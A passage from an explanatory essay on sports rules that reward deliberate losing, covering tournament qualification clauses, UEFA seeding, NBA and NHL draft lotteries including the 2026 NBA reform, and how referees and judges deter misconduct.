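The badminton players expected an easier route but could not be certain of it. Dagaev and Sonin give an example in which the benefit of losing is certain. Four teams, A, B, C and D, play one another in two separate round-robin tournaments, and the winner of each qualifies for an international competition. If the same team wins both, the runner-up of the first tournament takes the vacant place.

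Team A has won the first tournament, and Team B finished second. In the second tournament, only the match between A and B remains. The points below come from one set of results that fits the example, with three points for a win and one for a draw.

| Team | Points before the last match | If A beats B | If B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
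| Teams that qualify | | A and B | A and C |

If B loses, A wins both tournaments and B takes the vacant place. If B wins or draws, C wins the second tournament, so no place is vacant and B does not qualify.

Changing the rule for reassigning the vacant place cannot fix this. Dagaev and Sonin prove that when the same teams play in two or more round-robin tournaments, each with at least one place to award, there is always some set of results in which a team benefits from losing. The proof assumes at least four teams, more teams than places, and monotonic rankings without ties. It covers every rule that gives a vacant place to a team only if all the teams above it in that tournament also have places. The theorem does not show that such results are likely.

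A national league combined with a knockout cup is easier to repair. A team can never gain by losing a cup match, but it can gain by losing a league match if a vacant qualifying place may go to the losing cup finalist. Most European football associations had such a rule when Dagaev and Sonin wrote. The format gives teams no reason to lose only if every vacant place goes to the next team in the league.

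In May 2012, Lokomotiv Moscow came close to needing to lose a match. The top two teams in the Russian league would enter the Champions League, while the next three and the cup winner would enter the less valuable Europa League. If the cup winner finished in the top two, its Europa League place went to the losing finalist, but if it finished third to fifth, the place went to the team in sixth. Lokomotiv was sixth before its last league match, against Spartak Moscow, and the cup final between Dynamo Moscow and Rubin Kazan was still to come.

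Suppose Dynamo won the cup and its last league match, and Rubin drew its own last league match. If Lokomotiv won or drew, Dynamo would finish second in the league, and its Europa League place would go to Rubin. If Lokomotiv lost, Spartak would push Dynamo down to third, and Lokomotiv would qualify in sixth place. The situation did not arise because Rubin won the cup.

The clause that gave Greece and Iceland a reason to draw can also give a team a reason to lose. In European qualifying for the 2014 World Cup, comparisons between group runners-up left out matches against the sixth-placed team. Suppose a team is certain of second place, with two points from its matches against the fifth-placed team and three from its first match against the sixth. If it loses the return match and that result moves the sixth-placed team above the fifth, the three points count in the comparison instead of the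 two.

### A clause about vacant seeds

Organisers can introduce the same flaw when they decide how strong a team's opponents should be. For the Champions League's former group stage, UEFA sorted the 32 clubs into four pots and drew one club from each pot into every group, so a club in a higher pot avoided other strong clubs. Before 2015, UEFA put the title holder in Pot 1 and placed the other clubs using its ranking of their results in European competitions. Under these rules, a club could not gain by losing.

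From the 2015/16 season, UEFA reserved Pot 1 for the titleholder and the champions of the seven highest-ranked national associations. If the titleholder was also one of those champions, the champion of the eighth-ranked association took the remaining place. Csató (2020) shows in *The UEFA Champions League seeding is not strategy-proof since the 2015/16 season* how this clause could leave a club worse off for achieving a better result.

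The example is a slightly altered version of the 2014/15 season. Barcelona holds the Champions League title, but Real Madrid narrowly beats it to the Spanish league, so both are in Pot 1. Sevilla is the lowest-ranked club in Pot 2. Now suppose that Sevilla had taken a point from Real Madrid, making Barcelona the Spanish champion:

1. Barcelona would be both titleholder and champion, leaving a vacancy in Pot 1.
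2. PSV Eindhoven, the Dutch champion, would fill it.
3. Real Madrid would no longer be a champion and would drop to Pot 2.
4. Sevilla would have to make way and drop to Pot 3.

Sevilla would then play a club from Pot 2 instead of one from Pot 3. Using ratings of the clubs' strength, Csató estimates that Sevilla would have a 56 percent chance of beating an average opponent from Pot 2, compared with 74 percent for Pot 3. PSV's arrival would weaken Pot 1 a little, so by the same formula Sevilla's chance against an average opponent from that pot would rise from about 51 percent to 55 percent, which makes up for only a small part of the loss.

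Sevilla could hardly have planned for this, because it would have had to foresee the title race, the pots and the winner of the Champions League, whose final normally follows the end of the Spanish season. The example is therefore better evidence of unfairness than of a practical temptation to lose.

Csató proposes changing only the vacancy clause, so that the place in Pot 1 goes to the runner-up from the titleholder's own league. In the example, Real Madrid would stay in Pot 1 whichever club won the Spanish title, and Sevilla would stay in Pot 2. This follows Dagaev and Sonin's principle of filling vacancies through the league. UEFA had already corrected similar faults in its qualification rules, but when it introduced the 2018 seeding rule, it kept the vacancy clause and extended it to the Europa League holder.

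### Repairs and what they cost

Passing vacant places down the league has few drawbacks. It takes away an entry that the losing cup finalist got without winning the cup, although this may make the final less attractive. Fixed brackets are harder to repair because organisers value the features that cause the problem.

A pure knockout removes the incentive to lose, since a pair that loses is eliminated. Olympic badminton used this format before 2012. According to the Washington Examiner's *Badminton reacts to scandal with draw change* (2012), the federation introduced groups to give players more matches, and kept the groups after the scandal although players generally disliked them. With 16 pairs, a knockout with a bronze-medal match has 16 matches, while the London format had 32.

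Letting only group winners advance keeps the group matches but removes the first knockout round, which is the four quarter-finals in badminton and the eight round-of-16 matches in a 32-team World Cup. It would also have given both Wang and Yu and their Korean opponents a reason to win their match, since only one pair could advance. But one bad result can eliminate a very strong competitor. This rule would have eliminated Tian and Zhao, the eventual Olympic champions, because they finished second in their group.

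Organisers can instead draw the knockout stage after the groups have finished, as Kendall and Lenten suggest. The badminton federation adopted a partial version for the 2016 Olympics, in which group winners kept fixed positions in the bracket and a second draw placed the runners-up. In a statement printed in The Express Tribune's *Badminton*, the federation said this would remove any thought of trying to lose, "irrespective of other match results".

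That claim is too strong. Suppose the 2012 upset happened again under the new rule, with the winners of Groups A and B still in the same half of the bracket. Suppose also that pairs from the same group could not meet in the quarter-finals and that every remaining draw was equally likely. The table gives the earliest round in which a pair from Group A could meet Tian and Zhao.

| Finish in Group A | Quarter-final | Semi-final | Final |
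|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Second | 0% | 22% | 78% |

A pair that most wanted to avoid Tian and Zhao would still do better to finish second, because runners-up cannot meet one another in the quarter-finals. The incentive is weaker than in London, where losing ruled out an early meeting. A draw that ignored group positions would remove this advantage, but two pairs who had already qualified would then have no reason to try to win their match.

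A late draw also gives teams and supporters less time to prepare. This matters little when everyone is already in one arena, but it matters more in a football tournament spread over many cities.

Slate proposes letting the four group winners pick their quarter-final opponents, in an order set by lottery after the group stage. Winning the group would then bring a definite advantage, and nobody would pick Tian and Zhao until no easier opponent remained. This works well for a pair that mainly wants an easy quarter-final, but less well for the Chinese pairs, who wanted to stay apart. If every winner picked a runner-up and left the Chinese pairs until last, Wang and Yu would have had a two in three chance of avoiding Tian and Zhao until the final by losing, but only a one in two chance by winning.

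Slate concedes that a team sure of advancing could still deliberately lose to a weak opponent to eliminate a stronger rival, but notes that only one side would be trying to lose. Csató adds that in football's World Cup, letting teams choose opponents would either lengthen the tournament or need extra restrictions that make it less fair. It would also favour the teams that play the last group matches. Even so, he lists it among the fundamental changes worth considering, because in his simulations of the 2022 World Cup, reordering the matches and groups barely reduced the opportunities for tanking.

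## Draft lotteries and repeated attempts to stop deliberate losing

Unlike the organisers of Olympic badminton, a league that holds a draft openly rewards losing by letting its weakest teams choose first from the new players. Once a team has chosen a player, no other team in the league may sign that player. Fornwagner (2017), in *Incentives to lose revisited*, explains that leagues use drafts both to balance the teams and to avoid expensive bidding wars for young stars. Fornwagner cites mixed evidence on whether drafts do balance a league. Some research found this effect in American football and baseball, and other research found none in either sport.

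A team's record has two uses in such a league. It measures success, because the best records earn places in the play-offs, and it measures need, because the worst records earn the best picks. A win therefore helps a team on the first count and hurts it on the second. Banchio and Munro (2021), in *Targeting in Tournaments with Dynamic Incentives*, express the resulting choice as a condition. A team will try to win a game if

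(rise in play-off chance from winning) × V ≥ (rise in draft chance from losing) × D

where V is the value of a play-off place and D the value of a high pick. Suppose V and D are equal. Early in the season, a win might raise a team's play-off chance by 2 percentage points and a loss might raise its draft chance by 1, so the team should try. Once the team can no longer reach the play-offs, the left side is zero, and it should lose whenever a loss improves its pick at all.

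Banchio and Munro prove that if a league allocates draft picks using only final rankings, any rule that favours the lowest-ranked teams gives some team a reason to lose after some sequence of results. Tanking also makes a team's record a worse measure of need, because a team at the bottom may be weak or may have lost on purpose. Universities face the same difficulty when they give financial aid to students with the fewest assets, since families can move or spend their savings before they apply.

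### Four decades of changing odds

The National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's main men's league, has repeatedly changed its draft rules in response to this conflict. Until 1984 the worst teams in its two conferences tossed a coin for the first pick, and the other teams chose in reverse order of their records. In 1983–84 several teams seemed to be trying to finish last for the chance to sign Akeem Olajuwon, a star at the University of Houston. The league then introduced a lottery that gave all seven teams outside the play-offs an equal chance of the first pick. By 1990 the lottery again favoured the worst teams, giving 11 of the 66 balls to the team with the worst record, ten to the next worst, and so on down to one.

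The economists Beck Taylor and Justin Trogdon used these changes as a natural experiment. They compared teams already out of play-off contention with teams bound for the play-offs, adjusting for home advantage and the quality of both teams. The table gives their results as reported in Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, which appeared before the study was published.

| Season | Draft rule | Worst team's chance of the first pick | Eliminated teams' odds of losing, compared with play-off teams |
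|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Coin toss, then reverse order | 50% | About 2.5 times as high |
| 1984–85 | Equal lottery | 14% | No significant difference |
| 1989–90 | Weighted lottery | 17% | More than twice as high |

Baylor University describes eliminated teams as two and a half times "more likely" to lose. This must refer to the odds of losing, because a team that would normally lose half its games cannot lose 125 percent of them. On that reading, elimination in 1983–84 cut a team's chance of winning an otherwise even game from 50 percent to about 29 percent.

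The effect disappeared in 1984–85, when losing brought no better pick, although players on eliminated teams should have been just as discouraged as in the other two seasons. The middle season is therefore the most informative of the three, because it helps separate the draft incentive from discouragement, which may also make eliminated teams lose, although it is only one season. *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited* (Price, Soebbing and colleagues, 2010) extended the analysis to every NBA game from 1977 to 2007 and, according to Fornwagner, also found that teams lost more when they had an incentive to.

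The incentive to lose depends on how much a team's odds improve with each place it drops. The worst team's chance of the first pick was almost the same in 1985 and 1990, but dropping a place gained a team nothing in 1985 and added another ball, or 1.5 percentage points, in 1990. The 1990 lottery also decided only the first three picks, and the remaining teams still chose in reverse order of their records.

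Under the equal lottery, however, the best team outside the play-offs was as likely to get the first pick as the worst. Even the weighted version sometimes helped teams that hardly needed it. In 1993 Orlando won the first pick with one ball in 66, after winning as many games as it had lost. The league then raised the worst team's chance to 25 percent, which made finishing last more attractive. For the 2019 draft it lowered that chance to 14 percent, the same as for the second- and third-worst teams. In 2021 it formally adopted the play-in, a short tournament for the last play-off places, which gave more teams something to play for late in the season.

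### Who decides to lose

Fornwagner looked for evidence of a deliberate losing strategy in ice hockey, using data from 26 NHL seasons between 1987–88 and 2015–16. Excluding games that went beyond normal time, teams that missed the play-offs lost 58.6 percent of their games before elimination and 64.2 percent afterwards. After adjustments for opponents, venue and team strength, elimination significantly lowered a team's chance of winning in 17 of the seasons, by roughly 8 to 26 percentage points. Each further game after elimination lowered it by another 0.6 percentage points.

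Players rarely want to lose, but managers can choose which players to use. Fornwagner rated each player by the goals scored and conceded while he was on the ice before his team was eliminated. Normally, a player one standard deviation better than average played about 21 seconds more per game than average. After elimination, he played about 3 seconds less than average. The change is small compared with a typical 17 minutes on the ice, but it suggests that discouraged players are not the whole explanation. Managers may not have been trying to lose, though, because an eliminated team also has an honest reason to try out younger players.

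The hockey results give reason to doubt that flatter odds are enough to stop deliberate losing. For the 2015 draft, the league cut the last-placed team's chance of the first pick from 25 percent to 20 percent, yet that season had the largest effect of elimination in the sample. The prize was unusually good that year because scouts regarded Connor McDavid as the best prospect in years. The lottery also decided only the first pick, so the last-placed team was still sure of choosing first or second. A year later the league drew the first three picks by lottery, and elimination had no significant effect. These are single seasons with different players on offer, but they suggest that how far a team can fall in the draft order matters as well as its chance of picking first.

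Hill, in *Tournament incentives and performance*, studied the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA) from 2000 to 2019 and found that teams lost more often after elimination. The evidence was concentrated in the seasons after a 2015 lottery change meant to reduce tanking.

### The 2025–26 season and the vote of May 2026

In January 2026 Evan Wasch, an NBA executive, told The Ringer (2026) that past reforms had improved teams' incentives and behaviour. The league had fined Dallas $750,000 and Utah $100,000 in recent seasons. In February it fined Utah another $500,000 and Indiana $100,000. Commissioner Adam Silver said that tanking was worse than in recent memory, according to Sporty's *NBA approves draft lottery changes in effort to curtail tanking* (2026).

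Utah had kept two of its best players on the bench for the fourth quarter of two games, one of which it won anyway. Losing also helped Utah keep its draft pick. Teams often trade future picks with a protection, which lets the original team keep the pick if it falls within an agreed range. Utah would keep its 2026 pick only if it was in the top eight, so with a few more wins it could have had to give up the pick. It ended up choosing second. WCCB Charlotte's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026) reports that Utah, Washington, Indiana, Memphis and Brooklyn each won fewer than 18 percent of their games after the All-Star break in February. So many teams had never lost so regularly in that part of a season.

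On 28 May 2026 the team owners' representatives voted 29–1 for a new system, known as the 3-2-1 lottery after the number of balls a team can receive. The 16 teams in the lottery share 37 balls, and the league draws all 16 of their picks instead of only the first four. The rules apply to the 2027, 2028 and 2029 drafts and then expire unless the board votes to renew them. Hoops Rumors (2026) lists several further provisions:

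- The three worst teams cannot pick later than 12th.
- No team's own pick can be first in two consecutive years or in the top five in three.
- Teams can no longer protect traded picks in the range from 12th to 15th.
- The league can reduce a team's lottery odds or change its draft position if it believes the team is tanking.

Fines could reportedly reach $10 million, according to theScore's *NBA approves lottery reform, anti-tanking measures* (2026). A lost draft position fits the offense better than a fine because it takes away what the team was losing games to get. But officials still have to judge whether a team meant to lose.

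Memphis cast the only vote against. According to Hoops Rumors, the likely reason was the limit on repeated top-five picks, which reportedly counts the 2025 and 2026 drafts and still applies to a pick after it is traded. Utah chose fifth and then second in those years, so its 2027 pick cannot be in the top five. Memphis had traded for the best 2027 pick among three teams, including Utah.

### Where losing pays under the new odds

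The play-in involves the teams that finish seventh to tenth in each conference. The seventh and eighth play for one play-off place, and the loser then meets the winner of the game between the ninth and tenth for another. The balls are distributed as follows:

| Teams | Number of teams | Balls each | Chance of first pick | Average pick, before the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 5.4% | 8.9 |
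| Fourth- to tenth-worst records | 7 | 3 | 8.1% | 7.3 |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% | 8.9 |
| Losers of the two games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2.7% | 11.4 |

The lottery has 7 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 37 balls, so each ball has a 1/37, or 2.7 percent, chance of winning the first pick. The average picks are calculated using the probability that a team with *a* balls is drawn before a team with *b* balls, which is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The guarantee of a top-12 pick improves the three worst teams' average pick to a little over 8.

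A team at the bottom now has no reason to lose. If it drops from fourth-worst to third-worst, it loses a lottery ball. Between fourth-worst and tenth-worst, its position makes no difference to its odds. Under the 2019 odds, the fourth-worst team had a 12.5 percent chance of the first pick and the tenth-worst had 3 percent. But the draft gives a team in the middle of this range no reason to win either. A longtime league executive whose proposal TSN published criticizes flatter odds in general for making losing less desirable without pushing teams to win.

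The incentive to lose has moved to the edge of the play-in. A team that finishes 11th in its conference instead of tenth gains a lottery ball but loses its chance of reaching the play-offs. The next table shows this trade-off at each boundary, assuming that both teams are equally likely to win each play-in game. The last column shows how valuable the first pick must be, relative to a play-off place, for the drop to be worthwhile, ignoring differences between the other picks.

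| Drop | Change in chance of first pick | Change in play-off chance | First pick must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-worst to third-worst | −2.7 points | None | Never worthwhile |
| 10th to 11th in conference | +2.7 points | −25 points | 9 play-off places |
| 8th to 9th in conference | +4.1 points | −50 points | 12 play-off places |
| Losing the game between 7th and 8th | +2.7 points | −50 points | 18 play-off places |
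| 6th to 7th in conference | +1.4 points | −25 points | 18 play-off places |

A team that comes through the play-in from tenth place must then face the best team in its conference, so a future superstar could easily be worth more to the team's owner than nine such play-off appearances. Dropping to 11th also improves the average pick by about a place and a half, which further reduces what the team gives up. A team that expects to lose its play-in games gives up even less.

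Sixteen of the 30 teams reach the play-offs, so a lottery of 16 teams must include two play-off teams. The ninth- and tenth-placed teams receive their lottery balls for entering the play-in and keep them even if they win a play-off place, which weakens the incentive to lose. If they had to give up the balls after winning, they would have a reason to lose play-in games as well.

Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, predicted that tanking would shift up the standings in this way, and noted that teams had already dropped out of the play-in race to keep protected picks. The Dallas fine came from such a case in 2023, when the team rested players while it could still have qualified. The ban on protecting picks 12 to 15 removes one threshold near this boundary, though other protections remain possible.

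The reform also gives less help to teams that need it. Under the 2019 rules, the team with the worst record could pick no later than fifth, and its average pick was about 3.7. Now it can pick as late as 12th, and its average pick number has more than doubled. In Scientific American's *Tanking is ruining NBA basketball. Can math save it?*, Justin Olmanson of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln says the system will ironically ensure that the bottom three teams, which the league now penalises, are truly the weakest. Olmanson would instead divide the worst teams into three tiers, with better odds for the lower tiers and small differences within each. Most games would then matter less to the draft, but teams near the line between two tiers would still have a reason to lose.

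### The first weeks under the new rules

Evidence from the 2026–27 season is still very early. Before it began, bookmakers' forecasts of team wins suggested a more even league (Bellus, 2026, *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?*). About an eighth of the way through, Bennett (2026) wrote in *NBA's anti-tanking rules are showcasing a bigger problem in the league* that the reform might be working but that it was too early to tell. On 1 December, Engelmann (2026) wrote in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline* that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. He also identified 11th in the conference as the best place to finish.

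The trade market may have changed too. Teams that give up on a season usually sell their experienced players, and Orlando Magic Daily's *New NBA lottery system may give Orlando Magic an unexpected advantage* (2026) reported in November that few teams seemed to be selling. Fewer teams may have given up, or teams may have been waiting for the February trade deadline.

None of this tests the reform late in the season, when it matters most. The worst losing in 2025–26 came after the All-Star break, and teams will not know until the spring whether they are close to tenth place. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) argues that researchers should not simply classify teams as tanking or not, because the incentive changes at particular boundaries and the limits on repeated picks affect some teams more than others. A better test would compare how teams just inside and just outside the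 play-in places use their best players in the last weeks of the season, before and after the reform.

The lottery also does not necessarily favour weak teams that have traded their picks. On 2 December the Houston Rockets were tied for the league's best record and had the highest chance of the first pick (Amico, 2026, *Rockets, tied for NBA's best record, have highest odds for No. 1*). A team with that record gets no lottery balls of its own, so the Rockets' chance must have come from other teams' picks.

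### Ordering picks by wins after elimination

Other designs try to measure need in one part of the season and reward effort in another. Adam Gold proposed one in *NHL draft order based on mathematical elimination* (2010), and the Professional Women's Hockey League now uses it. Under the Gold Plan, a team starts collecting draft points once it can no longer reach the play-offs, and the team with the most points picks first, so every eliminated team has a reason to win. Weak teams have an advantage because they are usually eliminated earlier and have more games left to collect points.

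Before elimination, however, a team can gain by losing. theScore's *The NBA is flailing in its own tank* raises this objection: teams might lose early, drop out of contention and then start trying. A rough calculation shows how much they would gain. In an 82-game season with no ties, a team is out once its losses plus the wins of the last qualifying team exceed 82. If the team wins a share p of its games and the qualifying team wins a share r, this total rises by (1 − p) + r per game. One extra loss therefore brings elimination forward by 1 / (1 − p + r) games, which gives the team

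p / (1 − p + r)

more wins that count towards the draft. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.6, the gain is 0.23 wins. A deliberate loss before elimination is thus worth about a quarter as much as a win afterwards, so the Gold Plan weakens the incentive to lose without removing it. For a better team with p = 0.5, the gain is 0.45 wins. The exploit therefore pays best for teams that need the pick least, though they also have more hope of the play-offs to sacrifice.

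Benesh (2026), in *Reducing the Incentive to Tank*, tries to close this gap by hiding the date from which wins count. After the season, the league would count the losses of the sixth-placed team in the conference. Each team outside the play-offs would then receive credit for the games it won after exceeding that number of losses.

Benesh uses the Portland team of 2023–24, which won 21 games and lost 61, as an example. Under the Gold Plan, its wins would have started to count on 11 March, when its record was 18–46, for a score of 3. Under Benesh's plan, they would have started to count on 2 February, when Portland had 15 wins and lost its 34th game, one more than sixth-placed New Orleans lost all season. Its score would have been 6. If New Orleans had won its last game, Portland's wins would have started to count on 28 January instead. Portland could not have known in January whether winning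 or losing its next game would help it.

The uncertainty covers only part of the season. Since 2000 the sixth-placed team has lost between 28 and 41 games in a full season, so a team that wants a high pick can safely lose until it has 29 defeats. After that it can still estimate the likely date and act on that estimate. Benesh claims that in most seasons teams would have a reason to try to win at least half their games, but this leaves many early games in which they would not.

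Benesh's scores for past seasons also show that the neediest team may not score highest. In 2023–24, Houston went 41–41 and would have had the highest score in the league, 16, while Detroit went 14–68 and would have scored 11. A weak team that tries hard still loses most of its games. Benesh suggests guaranteeing the worst team a top-five pick, as the old NBA rules did, but that would restore some of the reward for finishing last. The scores also assume that teams would have played the same way under different rules.

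For Australian football, Liam Lenten and colleagues proposed that teams pick in the order they drop out of contention for the finals, with the first team eliminated picking first. Elimination fixes a team's place in the draft, so later losses gain it nothing. Later wins don't help it either, though they would under the Gold Plan. Just before elimination, however, two struggling teams would have a strong reason to lose, because the one eliminated first would gain a place in the draft. Banchio and Munro conclude that neither Gold's rule nor Lenten's is fully incentive compatible.

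Deliberate losing may be less of a problem in the Australian league. Fornwagner reports that Borland and colleagues found no drop in effort there when teams had an incentive to lose, and that they thought the benefit of finishing lower might be too small to matter.

### Freezing the odds or spreading them over several years

Banchio and Munro propose updating each team's draft odds during the season according to how likely it is to finish near the bottom, then freezing the odds before any team would gain by losing. They tested this on the seasons from 1985 to 1989, when the NBA used an equal lottery and, in their model, teams had no reason to lose. The worst team would have had a 39 percent chance of getting the first pick on average, compared with 14 percent under the equal lottery for most of that period. In the model, the change would not have increased tanking.

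The result assumes that every team values a play-off place at least as much as a high pick. If a team values the pick more, even an equal lottery gives it a reason to miss the play-offs, and the new NBA odds may do the same at the edge of the play-in. Munro told Scientific American that league officials also feared teams would start losing from the first day, and Ahmed models tanking from the start of the season. A team that begins with almost no hope of the play-offs has little to lose by tanking early. To prevent this, the league would have to freeze the odds before it knew much about which teams needed help.

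Basing a draft lottery on several seasons' records reduces the effect of each loss on any one draft. The WNBA uses two seasons' records, but each loss then counts towards two drafts, which may restore much of the incentive for a team that plans ahead to lose deliberately.

Under another proposal, the Carry-Over Lottery Allocation, teams collect lottery tickets for poor performance and keep them from year to year. A team loses some or all of its tickets when it reaches the play-offs or receives a high pick. Tannah Duncan, one of its designers, told Scientific American that when they applied the system to NBA records going back to 1999, the worst teams received the best picks over time. However, because reaching the play-offs reduces a team's tickets, a team with many tickets has a reason to finish just short of qualifying.

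## Referees, judges and penalties for not trying

Under most draft reforms, teams at some position in the standings still gain by losing. An organiser can instead leave the scoring rule alone, watch the competitors and punish conduct that defeats the rule's purpose, as the NBA does when it fines teams for tanking.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Economists usually analyse punishment with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. Janhuba and Čechová (2017), in *Criminals on the Field*, explain that a potential offender in this model weighs the benefit of an offence against the punishment and the chance of conviction. In the simplest version, an offence is worthwhile if

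gain > chance of detection × penalty

In *Learning to Play Nice*, Ahn, Janssen and colleagues (2005) give the example of an ice hockey defender who can trip an attacker who is through on goal. A trip that the referee misses raises the defending team's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. In their model, a team that does not fear retaliation should trip the attacker if the chance of detection is below two-thirds. This implies that a detected trip leaves the team 30 points worse off than an undetected one, since 2/3 × 30 = 20.

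The organiser can raise either number on the right-hand side. A harsher penalty costs less than extra officials, but it also makes every marginal decision more consequential. Since 2010 sprinters have been disqualified for a single false start, whereas previously the first one brought only a warning to the whole field. Kendall and Lenten judge that the change worked as intended, but it also led to Usain Bolt's disqualification from the 100 metres final at the 2011 World Championships. Australian football's Brownlow Medal, for the best and fairest player of the season, excludes anyone who is suspended, even for one match. In 1996 Corey McKernan tied for the most votes but missed a share of the medal because of an offence that Kendall and Lenten consider questionable at best.

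Starting equipment can time a sprinter's reaction, but nothing measures whether a basketball team is trying. A missed shot looks the same whether or not the player meant to miss. Resting a star may be tanking or sensible care of a sore knee, and a team that wants to lose will choose the methods with the best excuses. Officials will therefore miss some deliberate losers and punish some honest ones. What deters a team is the difference between the two risks:

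deterrent = (chance of punishment if guilty − chance if innocent) × penalty

Suppose officials would convict 60 percent of teams that lose on purpose and 10 percent of teams that try but play badly. A $500,000 fine then costs a deliberate loser an average of $250,000 more than a team that tried. If 10 of every 100 suspicious defeats are deliberate, officials will convict six guilty teams and nine innocent ones. Demanding stronger proof would spare most of the innocent teams but let more of the guilty ones escape.

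Football referees also used to have to judge intent when they penalised tackles. According to Reading Refs' *When Tackles Become Fouls*, a referee before 1995 would usually have given a free kick only for a foul he thought the player intended. The laws then dropped intent from most of these offences, so referees now judge what a player did. Rules against tanking can't drop intent, because playing badly is legal and only the intent makes it an offence.

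### Harsher penalties and more referees

In 1998, a new rule made a tackle from behind a sending-off offence. Witt (2005), in *Do Players React to Sanction Changes?*, compared the English Premier League seasons before and after the change. Although more offences now qualified for a red card, the number of red cards did not rise. Yellow-card fouls and fouls that brought no card both increased.

Del Corral and colleagues interpret this as substitution, with players replacing the tackle that now carried a heavier penalty with offences whose penalties had not changed. The expected-penalty calculation predicts this when an organiser raises the penalty for one offence but not for similar offences. Referees may also have hesitated to send players off and shown a yellow card instead, though this explains the extra fouls without a card less well. Two seasons in one league cannot settle the matter.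 If FIFA mainly wanted to protect players' legs, a switch to milder fouls was arguably a success.

To raise the chance of detecting fouls, the NHL tried using two referees instead of one in about a fifth of its games in 1998–99. Each team played ten of these games at home and ten away. The games were chosen essentially at random, so they should otherwise have been like the rest. The league used two referees in at least 50 of each team's games the next season and in every game from 2000.

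Recorded fouls did not fall. According to Ahn and colleagues' summary of the early studies, minor penalties increased and major ones decreased slightly. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, found little evidence that players offended less, and concluded that the second referee had barely changed the chance of punishment. If so, the experiment was a weak test of deterrence. Heckelman and Yates (2003), in *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*, separately estimated the infractions players committed and the penalties referees called, and found stricter enforcement but no significant deterrence. Janhuba and Čechová report that Heckelman and Yates thought fouls might be impulsive, in which case a model of players weighing penalties would not predict them.

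Depken and Wilson (2004) report in *Wherein Lies the Benefit of the Second Referee in the NHL?* that the second referee reduced fighting and penalty minutes. This can be consistent with the rise in minor penalties, because a minor penalty lasts two minutes and a major five. A game with one more minor and one fewer major has the same number of penalties but three fewer penalty minutes. Players may also retaliate less when referees catch more small fouls.

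Revenge matters in Ahn and colleagues' model, where the victim's team can send out a "goon", a player whose job is to hurt opponents who got away with something. A second referee catches the goon more often too, which weakens this private deterrent. Let q be the chance that referees penalise the goon. A team that expects retaliation should trip the attacker if its own chance of detection is below

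(6q + 1) / (6q + 3)

Suppose the second referee raises q from 50 to 75 percent and the chance of catching the original trip from 40 to 60 percent. The threshold rises from 67 to 73 percent. The team should still trip the attacker, and the only visible result is that referees penalise the same offence 50 percent more often.

Ahn and colleagues also looked beyond the two experimental seasons and found that penalty minutes per team per game fell from about 20 in 1994–95 to about 15 in 2002–03. Individual players did not behave differently, but teams changed which players they employed, and the salaries of goons fell. A comparison of games within one season would miss this change in hiring. However, once every game had two referees, there was no comparison group, so other changes in the sport may explain part of the decline.

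### What recorded fouls measure

A count of fouls combines what players did with what officials noticed:

recorded fouls = fouls committed × share that officials punish

If players commit 20 fouls in a game and officials punish half of them, the recorded count is 10. Suppose an extra official raises the share punished to 60 percent and players respond by committing only 18 fouls. The recorded count rises by 8 percent, to 10.8, even though players commit 10 percent fewer fouls. Economists call the increase in the share punished the monitoring effect and the drop in fouls committed the deterrence effect. If the recorded count had stayed at 10 with the extra official, players would have cut their fouls by a sixth.

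This makes a fall in recorded fouls more informative than a rise. McCormick and Tollison found that referees called fewer fouls in college basketball after a conference added a third official, although better monitoring alone would have raised the count. Other researchers later found a coding mistake in the data, but Janhuba and Čechová report that the corrected results still pointed to deterrence.

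Officials' positions matter as well as their number. The National Football League moved one of its seven officials from behind the defence to behind the offence, mainly for his safety. Kitchens found that penalties against the offence then rose by 14 percent and those against the defence fell by 17 percent. Defenders had no obvious reason to foul less after the move, so officials probably saw fewer of their fouls.

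Lopez and Snyder, in *Biased Impartiality Among National Hockey League Referees*, found that hockey referees also tend to even up the penalties between the two teams. A foul late in a game may therefore go unpunished because of an earlier call, so penalty counts may not reflect how many fouls were committed. The evidence that Spanish teams committed more sabotage under the three-point rule has the same weakness, because Del Corral and colleagues explicitly assume that the offences referees punish are directly related to the total number of offences.

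Reviewers can use video to measure players' behaviour separately from referees' decisions, if they apply one standard to every match. *Tackling the Tackle 2* (2023) describes a trial of a lower legal tackle height in men's amateur rugby. The researchers coded tacklers' body positions from recordings and separately measured how often referees penalised illegal tackles. An independent professional referee also reviewed the high tackles. With both measures, a league can tell whether penalties fell because players tackled lower or because referees enforced the law less strictly.

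Another test would be to add reviewers to two groups of matches and tell the players in only one group. Secret reviewers can affect only how many fouls are detected, so any difference in fouls between the groups would come from deterrence.

Without such data, researchers can compare fouls that carry different punishments. When college American football added an eighth official, Janhuba and Čechová found that more penalties were called overall, mostly against the team with the ball in the area the new official watched. They also found signs that the change deterred fouls with severe punishments. This fits the calculation, because the same rise in the chance of detection increases the expected punishment more when the penalty is larger.

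### When the score is itself an opinion

In sports where the score depends mostly on goals or tries, referees only influence it. In figure skating, the judges' opinions are the score, so the organiser has to worry about the judges' incentives as well as the skaters'. People's ratings sometimes play the same role when developers train an AI system.

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian skating pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four. The French judge said her federation had pressed her to support the Russians so that a French couple would get help in ice dance, but she later withdrew the allegation. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a second set of gold medals.

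The International Skating Union (ISU) then replaced the old marks out of 6.0. Under the new system, a technical panel identifies each jump, spin or lift, which has a set base value, and the judges grade how well the skaters performed it. They also mark broader qualities such as skating skills. Itemised marks make it harder for a judge to justify a placing decided in advance. The ISU also had a computer choose at random which judges' marks would count, so a traded vote might not. Finally, it stopped showing which judge had given which mark, hoping that judges who traded votes could no longer check whether their partners had kept the bargain.

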